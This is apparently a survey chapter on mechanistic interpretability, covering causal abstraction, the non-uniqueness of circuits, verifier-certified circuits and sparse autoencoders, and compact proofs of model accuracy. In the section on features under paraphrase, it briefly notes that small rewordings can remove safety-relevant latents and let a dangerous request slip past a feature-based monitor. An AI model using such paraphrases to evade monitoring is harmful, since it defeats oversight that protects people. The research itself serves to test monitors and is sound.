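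The way values are replaced can greatly affect the resulting circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, extracted thousands of circuits from GPT-2 small on this task. The replacement method and the kind of prompt that supplied the new values together accounted for 78.8 percent of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements a particular algorithm. It matches each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a part of the network. The network implements the algorithm if it agrees with the algorithm both in normal use and after matching changes to a variable and its corresponding part. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that looking at the weights of a network trained to compare two pairs of objects gives no insight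 into whether it uses the proposed algorithm.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which applies patching to both the network and the algorithm. We take a part's activation from one input, the source, and insert it while the network runs on another, the base. We then make the same swap with the algorithm's matching variable and compare the algorithm's output with the network's.

For example, take a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1:

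n₁ = ReLU(a + b), n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = n₁ − 2n₂

An output above 0.5 counts as true. The proposed algorithm computes P = a OR b and Q = a AND b, then returns P AND NOT Q. The claim is that n₁ holds P and n₂ holds Q.

Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we swap Q. In the algorithm, P stays 1 and Q changes from 1 to 0, so the answer changes from false to true. In the network, n₁ stays 2 and n₂ changes from 1 to 0, so the output rises from 0 to 2, which counts as true, as the algorithm predicted.

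Suppose instead that someone claims n₂ holds b and the output neuron compares it with a. If so, replacing n₂'s value on the base input (1, 0) with its value on the source input (0, 1) should make the network compare a = 1 with b = 1 and answer false. But n₂ is 0 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still answers true, which shows that the claim is wrong.

Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Four inputs make 16 pairs. The first algorithm agrees with the network on all 16, whether we swap P or Q. The wrong claim still agrees on 9, or 56 percent, so a score supports an algorithm only if it is well above what a wrong one would get. In large models, researchers test a sample of pairs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that researchers usually report only this number, which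 doesn't show where an algorithm fails.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

Méloux and colleagues asked whether these tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that made no errors. To interpret a circuit, they chose a cut-off for each neuron, counted activations on one side as 1 and on the other as 0, and looked for a logic gate that fitted. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

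In another such network, for example, one neuron detects "not both inputs are 1" with a cut-off of 0.777 and "exactly one input is 1" with a cut-off of 0.987. The activation for (0, 0) lies between the two cut-offs, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. An algorithm with a three-valued variable could cover both interpretations, so part of the total comes from allowing only two values. However, the search left out gates spread over several neurons, which could have raised the total.

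Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 different ways in total. Uniqueness theorems for features wouldn't determine which algorithm the network uses, because they concern only what it represents.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. A large model trained on many tasks might therefore have fewer alternative explanations than its size suggests, but nobody can enumerate them to find out. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits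 in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large layers.

### How flexible the mapping may be

In a language model, a variable may lie along a direction that matches no single neuron. Distributed alignment search looks for such directions by learning a rotation of the activation space. It rotates the base and source activations, swaps some of their coordinates and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the model's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

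The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and some networks may store information in more complicated ways. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible map is allowed, essentially any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer keeps all information about the input and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm. The map can then act much like a lookup table, sending each swapped vector to some activation that gives the desired output.

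In experiments, flexible maps succeeded even where the theorem did not apply. On indirect object identification, they reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Pythia-410M began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Rotations came close to a perfect score only after training, so they could distinguish a model that does the task from one that doesn't. Even with a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could not align a small network that compares pairs with an algorithm that copies the first input, probably because the map was too small.

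The obvious reply is to restrict the map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that any invertible map shows implementation in a minimal sense, because it gives precise control over the network. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs, which a map fitted to known inputs may not. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency. This is a good reason to start with linear maps, but they may miss variables that are stored nonlinearly. For example, some small recurrent networks store a symbol's position in the length of a vector, which no linear map can isolate.

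*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends giving each variable a separate part of the system, checking for causal influences that the map ignores, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### False features from linear maps

Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. It also represents the subject's gender, but does not use it to choose the verb. Let an activation be (g, m), where g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and m is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Only m affects the verb. Now use the linear map

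(g, m) → (g, m − g)

The map sends the base "man" from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0) and the source "woman" from (1, −1) to (1, −2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives (1, 1). The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose it, because the map has connected two directions that the model keeps separate.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and found one for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B. They also found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model adds 27 and 64, it should carry a one from 7 + 4. Replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation could not produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

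Two further results cast doubt on this apparent carry variable. When the researchers removed the two dimensions their map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, though the model may have compensated elsewhere. They could also make the same carry information shift answers by amounts other than ten, which would not be expected of a real carry variable. Anyone who finds a variable by training a map should therefore check whether the model needs it and whether the same method can also find variables that make no sense.

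### How circuits change with the settings

To test whether different researchers would reach the same conclusion about one model, Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the replacement values and the measure of behaviour. The options all came from published work and gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most involved and how many components took part.

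Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5 percent) to a few components, mainly in late layers. Using the same measure of behaviour throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 percent.

The median overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by edges in either) was 4 percent, but differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can't overlap by more than 0.1 percent with one of 10,000, even if it lies entirely inside it. It is fairer to compare circuits of equal size, and to compare only the conclusions drawn from them about which layers matter. These conclusions disagreed 27.1 percent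 of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits. The search therefore finds something real, but a reader of a single circuit study would still have good reason to doubt its conclusion about which layers matter.

If the circuits were different descriptions of the same mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale found almost no such agreement beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results come from one small model and one task, and larger models might behave differently.

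The rule for breaking ties can determine the conclusion of a circuit comparison. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs, then compared the ten most used attention heads in the circuits of an ordinary model and a sparse one, whose weights were mostly zero. The average overlap was 0.666, but many heads had equal scores, and the software had ranked those by their order in the model. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

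Other findings were better supported. Some components appeared in the circuit for a proof that combines two rules but not in the circuit for either rule alone. Removing them from the sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5 percent or more. A claim about what a group of components does can therefore be sound even when it is uncertain exactly which components belong to the group.

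### Settling for prediction or control

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that explanations need not be unique as long as they predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search on these grounds in 2024, after Makelov and colleagues showed that the method can work through pathways that are normally dormant.

For someone who only wants to change an output, this may well be enough. But it means giving up the claim that the network uses the proposed algorithm, which can matter in practice. For example, the supposed carry variable lets a researcher change the tens digit of a sum, but removing it doesn't stop Llama from carrying. Two explanations that have predicted equally well so far may also give different predictions for a new input, and their past success gives no reason to trust one over the other.

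*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats usefulness as one of several virtues, including simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change makes it fit worse or adds more complexity than the improved fit justifies. The carry variable does badly on this test because a similar map could have produced a different shift. Simplicity is less decisive, because choosing the sparsest circuit in the XOR networks still left more than one explanation.

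Researchers can also ask only whether two models work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each model by editing components outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model.

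They tried this on 600 transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale where 1 means two models are indistinguishable by the test, different algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 on average with one another, but only 0.01 with those based on counting. On indirect object identification, the test also grouped the Pythia models together and separated them from GPT-2, in line with earlier circuit studies. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model in place of a large one that works the same way. But using the test on trained models requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and in Mahale's experiment that depended heavily on the settings.

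## Checking explanations with neural network verifiers

An intervention tests an explanation only on the inputs and replacement values that researchers try, whereas a verifier checks it for every input in a continuous region.

### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs, and a condition that the output must never meet. For example, the region might contain every image whose pixels are all within 0.01 of those in a photograph of a stop sign, and the condition might be that some other class scores higher than "stop sign". The verifier tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output, or to find a counterexample, but it may run out of time before doing either. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

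The simplest method, interval propagation, takes the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a network has one ReLU neuron and computes

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, for x between −1 and 1

and we want to prove that y never falls below −0.1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the bounds puts y between −0.5 and 1.5, which proves nothing useful. The lower bound combines ReLU(x) = 0 with x = 1, and these can't occur together.

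We get better bounds by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

Subtracting 0.5x throughout shows that y lies between 0 and 0.5, which is its exact range. The lower line gives a valid bound with any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 would again allow y to reach −0.5, so modern verifiers search for good slopes. If that isn't enough, they split the region. The ReLU is x for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x ≤ 0, so each half is easy. But in a larger network, every extra neuron they split can double the number of cases.

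The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. It came first among 13 tools in the field's annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the networks in its main benchmark for image-classification transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000.

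A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even a correct verifier usually models the network with exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the network as it runs.

### Sufficient reasons

Researchers first used verifiers to check explanations of a prediction in terms of the network's input. One such explanation, a sufficient reason, is a part of the input, such as a set of pixels in an image, that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, whatever values the rest takes. Early definitions let the rest take any values, but newer ones usually keep it within a distance ε of its actual values. To test a proposed sufficient reason, a researcher fixes that part of the input, lets the rest vary within ε, and uses the verifier to search for an input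 that the network assigns to another class.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small ReLU network. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. Suppose the second and third features are fixed at 1 while the first varies from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such bounds through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so the two fixed features are a sufficient reason for the prediction. The third feature is also sufficient by itself.

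Fixing every input feature always guarantees the prediction, so the aim is to find a small set that also guarantees it. The *VeriX* system (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) tries to free the features one at a time. In an example with nine features, the verifier proves that the first three can vary together without changing the prediction. When the fourth varies too, the verifier finds a counterexample, so the fourth stays fixed. At the end only features 4, 5 and 8 are still fixed, each with a counterexample that shows why. None of the three can be freed, but going through the features in another order might give a smaller set.

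VeriX's explanation for a handwritten 2 included part of the black background as well as the white strokes. This makes sense because extra strokes in that part of the background might turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. A method that selects only prominent parts of the image would miss the background.

Bassan and colleagues compared verified explanations with those from Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that judge sufficiency by sampling. On three image datasets, the explanations from Anchors and SIS were sufficient for at most 25 percent of images, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for 3 percent or fewer. The verified explanations were always sufficient, but they took an average of 122 seconds per image for handwritten digits and almost three hours for traffic signs, compared with about a second or less for Anchors.

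Those times already include a shortcut. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly and give each merged neuron a range of outputs wide enough to cover the error from merging, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, they check whether the counterexample also holds for the original network. If it doesn't, they undo some of the merging and try again. This reduced the time by 36 to 56 percent.

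A proven explanation can still be hard to read. With a limit of 100 seconds, the explanations for handwritten digits contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average. If ε is so small that no change within it can alter the prediction, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation is uninformative. Even a small sufficient reason describes only the input, not what the network does with it.

### Certifying a circuit

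Similarly, a circuit is a set of the network's components that should give the right output whatever happens to the other components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to search for circuits that provably match the network on every input in a region.

An example shows what ordinary circuit discovery can miss. Suppose the network computes

G(x) = x + ReLU(x − 1)

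and a proposed circuit removes the ReLU neuron by setting it to zero, so that C(x) = x. At x = 1 the two agree exactly. At x = 1.1 they differ by 0.1. If the tolerance is 0.05, a test at x = 1 accepts the circuit, but a verifier that checks everything from 0.9 to 1.1 finds the counterexample.

Verifiers normally examine one network, but this question involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, and bound the difference between the outputs. The shared input makes the bound tighter. If we bounded the two separately, G would lie between 0.9 and 1.2 and C between 0.9 and 1.1, which would allow a difference as large as 0.3. In the joint network, x cancels and leaves ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 0.1. The newest version of the competition's file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties of several networks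 directly.

A second guarantee covers the values that replace the removed components. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the removed components take the values they have when the full network runs on any nearby input z. In the example, x = 1 and the removed neuron takes the value ReLU(z − 1). For z between 0.9 and 1.1, this value lies between 0 and 0.1, so the output stays within 0.1 of G(1). Hadad and colleagues call the two guarantees input robustness and patching robustness. A verifier can certify both at once on a larger joint network.

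### Four kinds of minimality

A circuit that contains the whole network would pass both tests, so a useful circuit should also be small. "Small" can mean several things, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a network of six components. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and ⊕ stands for XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six components. v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is always x₂. A circuit works if the XOR of its components is also x₂ for every input.

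| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is needed | All six: removing v₁ breaks the circuit, but v₆ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃: removing v₂ and v₃ together would still leave a working circuit |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄: x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither works alone |
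| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅. By its definitions that circuit is locally minimal as well, since removing any one of the five breaks it.)

A search that removes one component at a time would drop v₆ and then be unable to remove any of the other five. This happens because adding a component can break a working circuit. For example, v₁ works alone but not together with v₂. If additions never broke a working circuit, a single pass through the components would always end with a subset-minimal circuit.

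Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit has to satisfy both guarantees at once, under two conditions. The region that supplies replacement values must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that some single input in that region could produce. The second condition is very strong, because a network computes its later activations from its earlier ones, so a mixture from two inputs usually won't match the activations any single input produces.

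Under the same conditions, the smallest working circuit can be found from the groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each such group, so the smallest set that does is the smallest working circuit. Listing all the groups would take too long, so Hadad and colleagues listed only those with up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs on handwritten digits, the circuit from the simple one-pass search matched this limit, so no smaller circuit would work.

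The minimal explanation isn't unique here, just as the sparsest circuit isn't unique in the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues. Both v₁ alone and the pair v₂, v₄ are subset-minimal, but the first uses x₂ directly and the second recovers it from two other values.

### How certified circuits compare with sampled ones

Hadad and colleagues ran the same one-pass search in two ways on four small vision networks. The sampling version removed a component if the circuit stayed within tolerance on a batch of three images. The certified version removed a component only if α,β-CROWN proved that the circuit stayed within tolerance in a region around all three. The table gives averages for input robustness.

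| Network's task | Components | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

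The sampling version took less than a second. The certified circuits were robust in 100 percent of cases, but that follows from how the search works, so it is more informative that they needed so few extra components. The results for replacement values were similar. Circuits found by setting the removed components to zero or to their averages were robust in 33 to 63 percent of cases, and the certified search took 3 to 90 minutes. These percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31 percent of circuits in the CIFAR-10 experiment on replacement values.

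The comparison somewhat understates how well sampling can work, because three unaltered images are a very weak test. Checking a few hundred slightly altered copies, or using gradients to search for copies on which a circuit fails, would probably catch many of the fragile circuits in far less time than a proof takes.

The guarantee also covers only the score for the correct class, which may differ from the network's by up to 2 for digits and photographs and up to 5 for traffic signs. It doesn't limit changes in the other scores, so a certified circuit could still choose a different class. For digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that preserves at least half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up. With this rule, 73 percent of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified ones were larger, averaging 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2.

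Larger input regions require larger circuits. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified ones kept about 29 of the 34 neurons. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little, so extending the proof to more inputs makes the circuit less useful as an explanation.

### Certifying a sparse autoencoder or transcoder

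These circuits consist of the network's own neurons and filters. Many explanations of language models instead use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder, which stands in for part of the model. Researchers usually measure how well the SAE or transcoder matches the model on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study how bad the match can get when someone rewords the text.

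They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, chose a word with many meanings in each, and reworded the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary database, a medium one replaced every content word, and in a major one a language model rewrote the sentence. They recorded the activation at the chosen word for each version and found the smallest box that contains all the activations. For example, if two versions gave (1, 4) and (3, 2), the box would run from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 2 to 4 in the second.

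The certificate is a number δ such that, for every activation h in the box, no coordinate of the error is larger than δ:

for an SAE: |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ
for a transcoder: |MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ

As with circuits, the verifier treats the difference as a single network. Repeated runs narrow down the smallest δ that the verifier can prove, which is an upper limit on the worst error. A gradient search for bad activations gives a lower limit.

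This is practical for an SAE, even one with thousands of latents, because it has only one nonlinear layer. Ladner and Althoff enclose each latent's activation function between straight lines, then multiply the encoder and decoder into one matrix the size of the residual stream. This let them check an SAE with 24,576 latents on a laptop, typically in about a minute and a half per sentence and layer. TopK and JumpReLU are harder to bound than ReLU. With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on all the others, and JumpReLU jumps at its threshold, so straight lines enclose it poorly.

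For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the worst error was typically below 1, about the size of the change that the rewording made to the residual stream. Errors were much larger in later layers. The gradient search also found larger errors there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase.

### Features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff also measured how much the 20 strongest latents for the original sentence overlap with the 20 strongest at the worst point they could find in the box. The overlap is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one, and the table shows averages over layers.

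| Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 latents stay on the list, and 0.13 means that about 5 do.

One example sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. On the word "culture", four of the eight strongest latents in Gemma 2 2B's SAE have labels related to biology, such as mold growth. A search inside the box for minor paraphrases, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", found a case where all four drop out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those labels might let a dangerous request through.

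But the search could move the activation to any point in the box, and most of those points don't correspond to any sentence. In the earlier example, the box contains (3, 4), which neither version produced. With hundreds of coordinates, nearly all of the box consists of combinations like this. Real paraphrases may therefore disturb the features much less than the table suggests.

Changed features may reflect a change in the model's computation rather than a fault in the SAE. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21 percent of the minor paraphrases, and an accurate SAE should show a difference when the computation changes. A useless SAE whose latents never changed would have a perfect overlap of 1, so the overlap is informative only if the SAE also has a small error.

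### Training for tighter certificates

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's SAE at layer 6 with a loss that penalises both the error on the original activation and the size of the range of possible errors in each box. The certified bound fell by about 90 percent. The SAE also became sparser, with an average of 13.9 active latents instead of 74.4, but its reconstruction of ordinary text got slightly worse.

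The original bound was so large that a 90 percent reduction still leaves a large one. In a test of different settings for this method, the typical certified error was about 50 in the worst coordinate, while the typical box extends only about 0.7 from its centre. The true worst error may be far smaller than 50, but the certificate can't show that the SAE tracks differences between paraphrases. For much smaller boxes, which extend only 0.01 in every direction, retraining nearly tripled the bound, from 11 to 30. The method therefore seems to produce fewer extreme errors further from the original sentence but reduce accuracy close to it.

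The verifier can also prove that particular latents stay in the top 20. Suppose the list has only two places, and the values of three latents can vary within these ranges:

| Latent | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

Only B can reach A's lowest value, so A is certain to keep one of the two places. Both A and C can exceed B's lowest value, so B might lose its place. By this test, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 latents were certain to stay, even after retraining. The others may stay too, since the test assumes that all competing latents could reach their highest values at once.

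Each of these certificates covers only one layer. The boxes come from the paraphrases that Ladner and Althoff tried, so another rewording of the same sentence could fall outside them. A proof for the whole model would have to start with a region around the input words and follow it through every layer, but bounds on attention layers tend to become too loose for this.

Ladner and Althoff suggest verifying each block separately and then showing that all its possible outputs lie inside the next block's box. That would link the certificates into one proof, but the current boxes are too small. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they would need to be about five times as large.

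## Turning an interpretation into a proof of accuracy

Hadad and colleagues certified circuits only for small regions around particular images. A proof of a network's accuracy on a whole task has to cover every possible input, and there are usually too many to check one by one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested that a correct account of how the network works should lead to a shorter proof that it performs well, so the proof also tests the account.

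If a task has finitely many inputs, running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long. At the other extreme, an empty proof guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero. A good interpretation should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input but still guarantees a high accuracy.

Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. A computer then carries out the calculation on one network's weights. The interpretation only guides the choice of calculation, so a wrong interpretation can't make the guarantee false, but it will probably make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful.

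### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP, and a 32-dimensional residual stream. On average, they were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

The head's QK circuit makes it attend more to larger numbers, and its OV circuit copies the numbers it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.236 when a number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.44 (e^1.236) times the weight of the number one below it. If the head attends to only one number, that number's output score is about 21.7 above the average for the others.

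We can use these figures to estimate how far the score for 50 is above the score for 49 in a few sequences. The lead is 21.7 times the difference between their total attention weights.

| Sequence | Weight on 50 | Weight on 49 | Lead of 50 over 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 50, 7, 31 | 1.00 | 0 | 21.7 |
| 12, 50, 7, 49 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 11.9 |
| 49, 50, 49, 49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.5 |

A distant runner-up such as 31 gets almost no attention. A close one matters much more, especially if it occurs several times. In the last sequence, the lead is so small that parts of the model outside this account could change the answer. For example, the last number also affects the output directly through the residual stream, typically by about 2.5.

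Only 252 of the 16.8 million sequences consist of a number and three copies of the next lower number. The proofs leave many more sequences than that unverified, because they have to allow for larger errors than the models make.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof. The table shows three of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
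|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |

The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. For the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, the proof instead checks simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, which have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other distinct number. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. Multiplying the right answer's lead over a rival by the softmax's total turns it into a sum of separate terms, one for each position, so one 10 and one 30 can't do more harm than two copies of whichever is worse. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

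The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers. It treats all numbers far enough below the largest as if they were the most harmful of them, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the head hardly attends to them. It also bounds different parts of the model separately, which can weaken the guarantee a lot. Suppose one part adds 10 to the lead when a certain token is present, another subtracts 10 for the same token, and both add nothing otherwise. Their effects always cancel, but their separate worst cases are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

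The reduction in computation is much greater for longer lists. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

### Assuming the worst

A proof that covers every input has to assume that each unexplained component takes the most harmful value it could have. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation, which sets the component to zero or to its average, isn't enough because the component's real values may do more harm.

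The guarantee therefore depends on how much of the network the interpretation explains. Some of the proofs replace the matrix of attention scores with its strongest direction. This direction corresponds to the size of a number and is about 620 times as strong as the next. Among proofs of the same kind, models in which this direction was more dominant tended to have higher guarantees.

Across different kinds of proof, however, those that used more of the interpretation were shorter and gave weaker guarantees. Simplifying the network in a proof inevitably weakens the guarantee somewhat, even if the interpretation is good, so it is fairest to compare interpretations using proofs of similar length.

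### Proofs about other small networks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to transformers with an MLP, which they trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP turns waves such as cos(k(a + b)/2) into waves of twice the frequency, cos(k(a + b)), but they had shown this only by running the MLP on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a curve.

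This makes a short proof possible. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the positions and widths of the rectangles limit the error, whatever numbers the network is adding. For the four main frequencies of one model, the proof's upper bounds on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Much of the gap arises because rectangles that are too large partly cancel others that are too small, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for this.

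Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier studies had given different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues proposed a third that accounts for the main observations of both studies. They turned this explanation and one of the earlier ones into proofs of accuracy.

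The proof constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the real network's lead can differ by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If the lead could differ by 6, the proof counts that input as wrong.

A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks and ran about three times as fast as brute force. The older explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of them. When Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which their own proof had failed, they found that many worked differently from their explanation, so the failed proofs had helped them find where their understanding was incomplete.

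Interventions had been less informative. The authors of the older explanation had supported it with a series of them, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the explanation could not fit. Still, a useless guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever wrote the proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and considered them promising because they take many explanatory virtues into account. (Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.)

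### Errors that grow with depth

Compounding errors are a problem even in these networks, which all have only one hidden layer or one transformer layer. The matrix of attention scores in Gross and colleagues' models is a product of several smaller matrices. Replacing the whole product with its strongest direction causes only a small error. But simplifying each factor separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives a bound on the total error that is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee useless.

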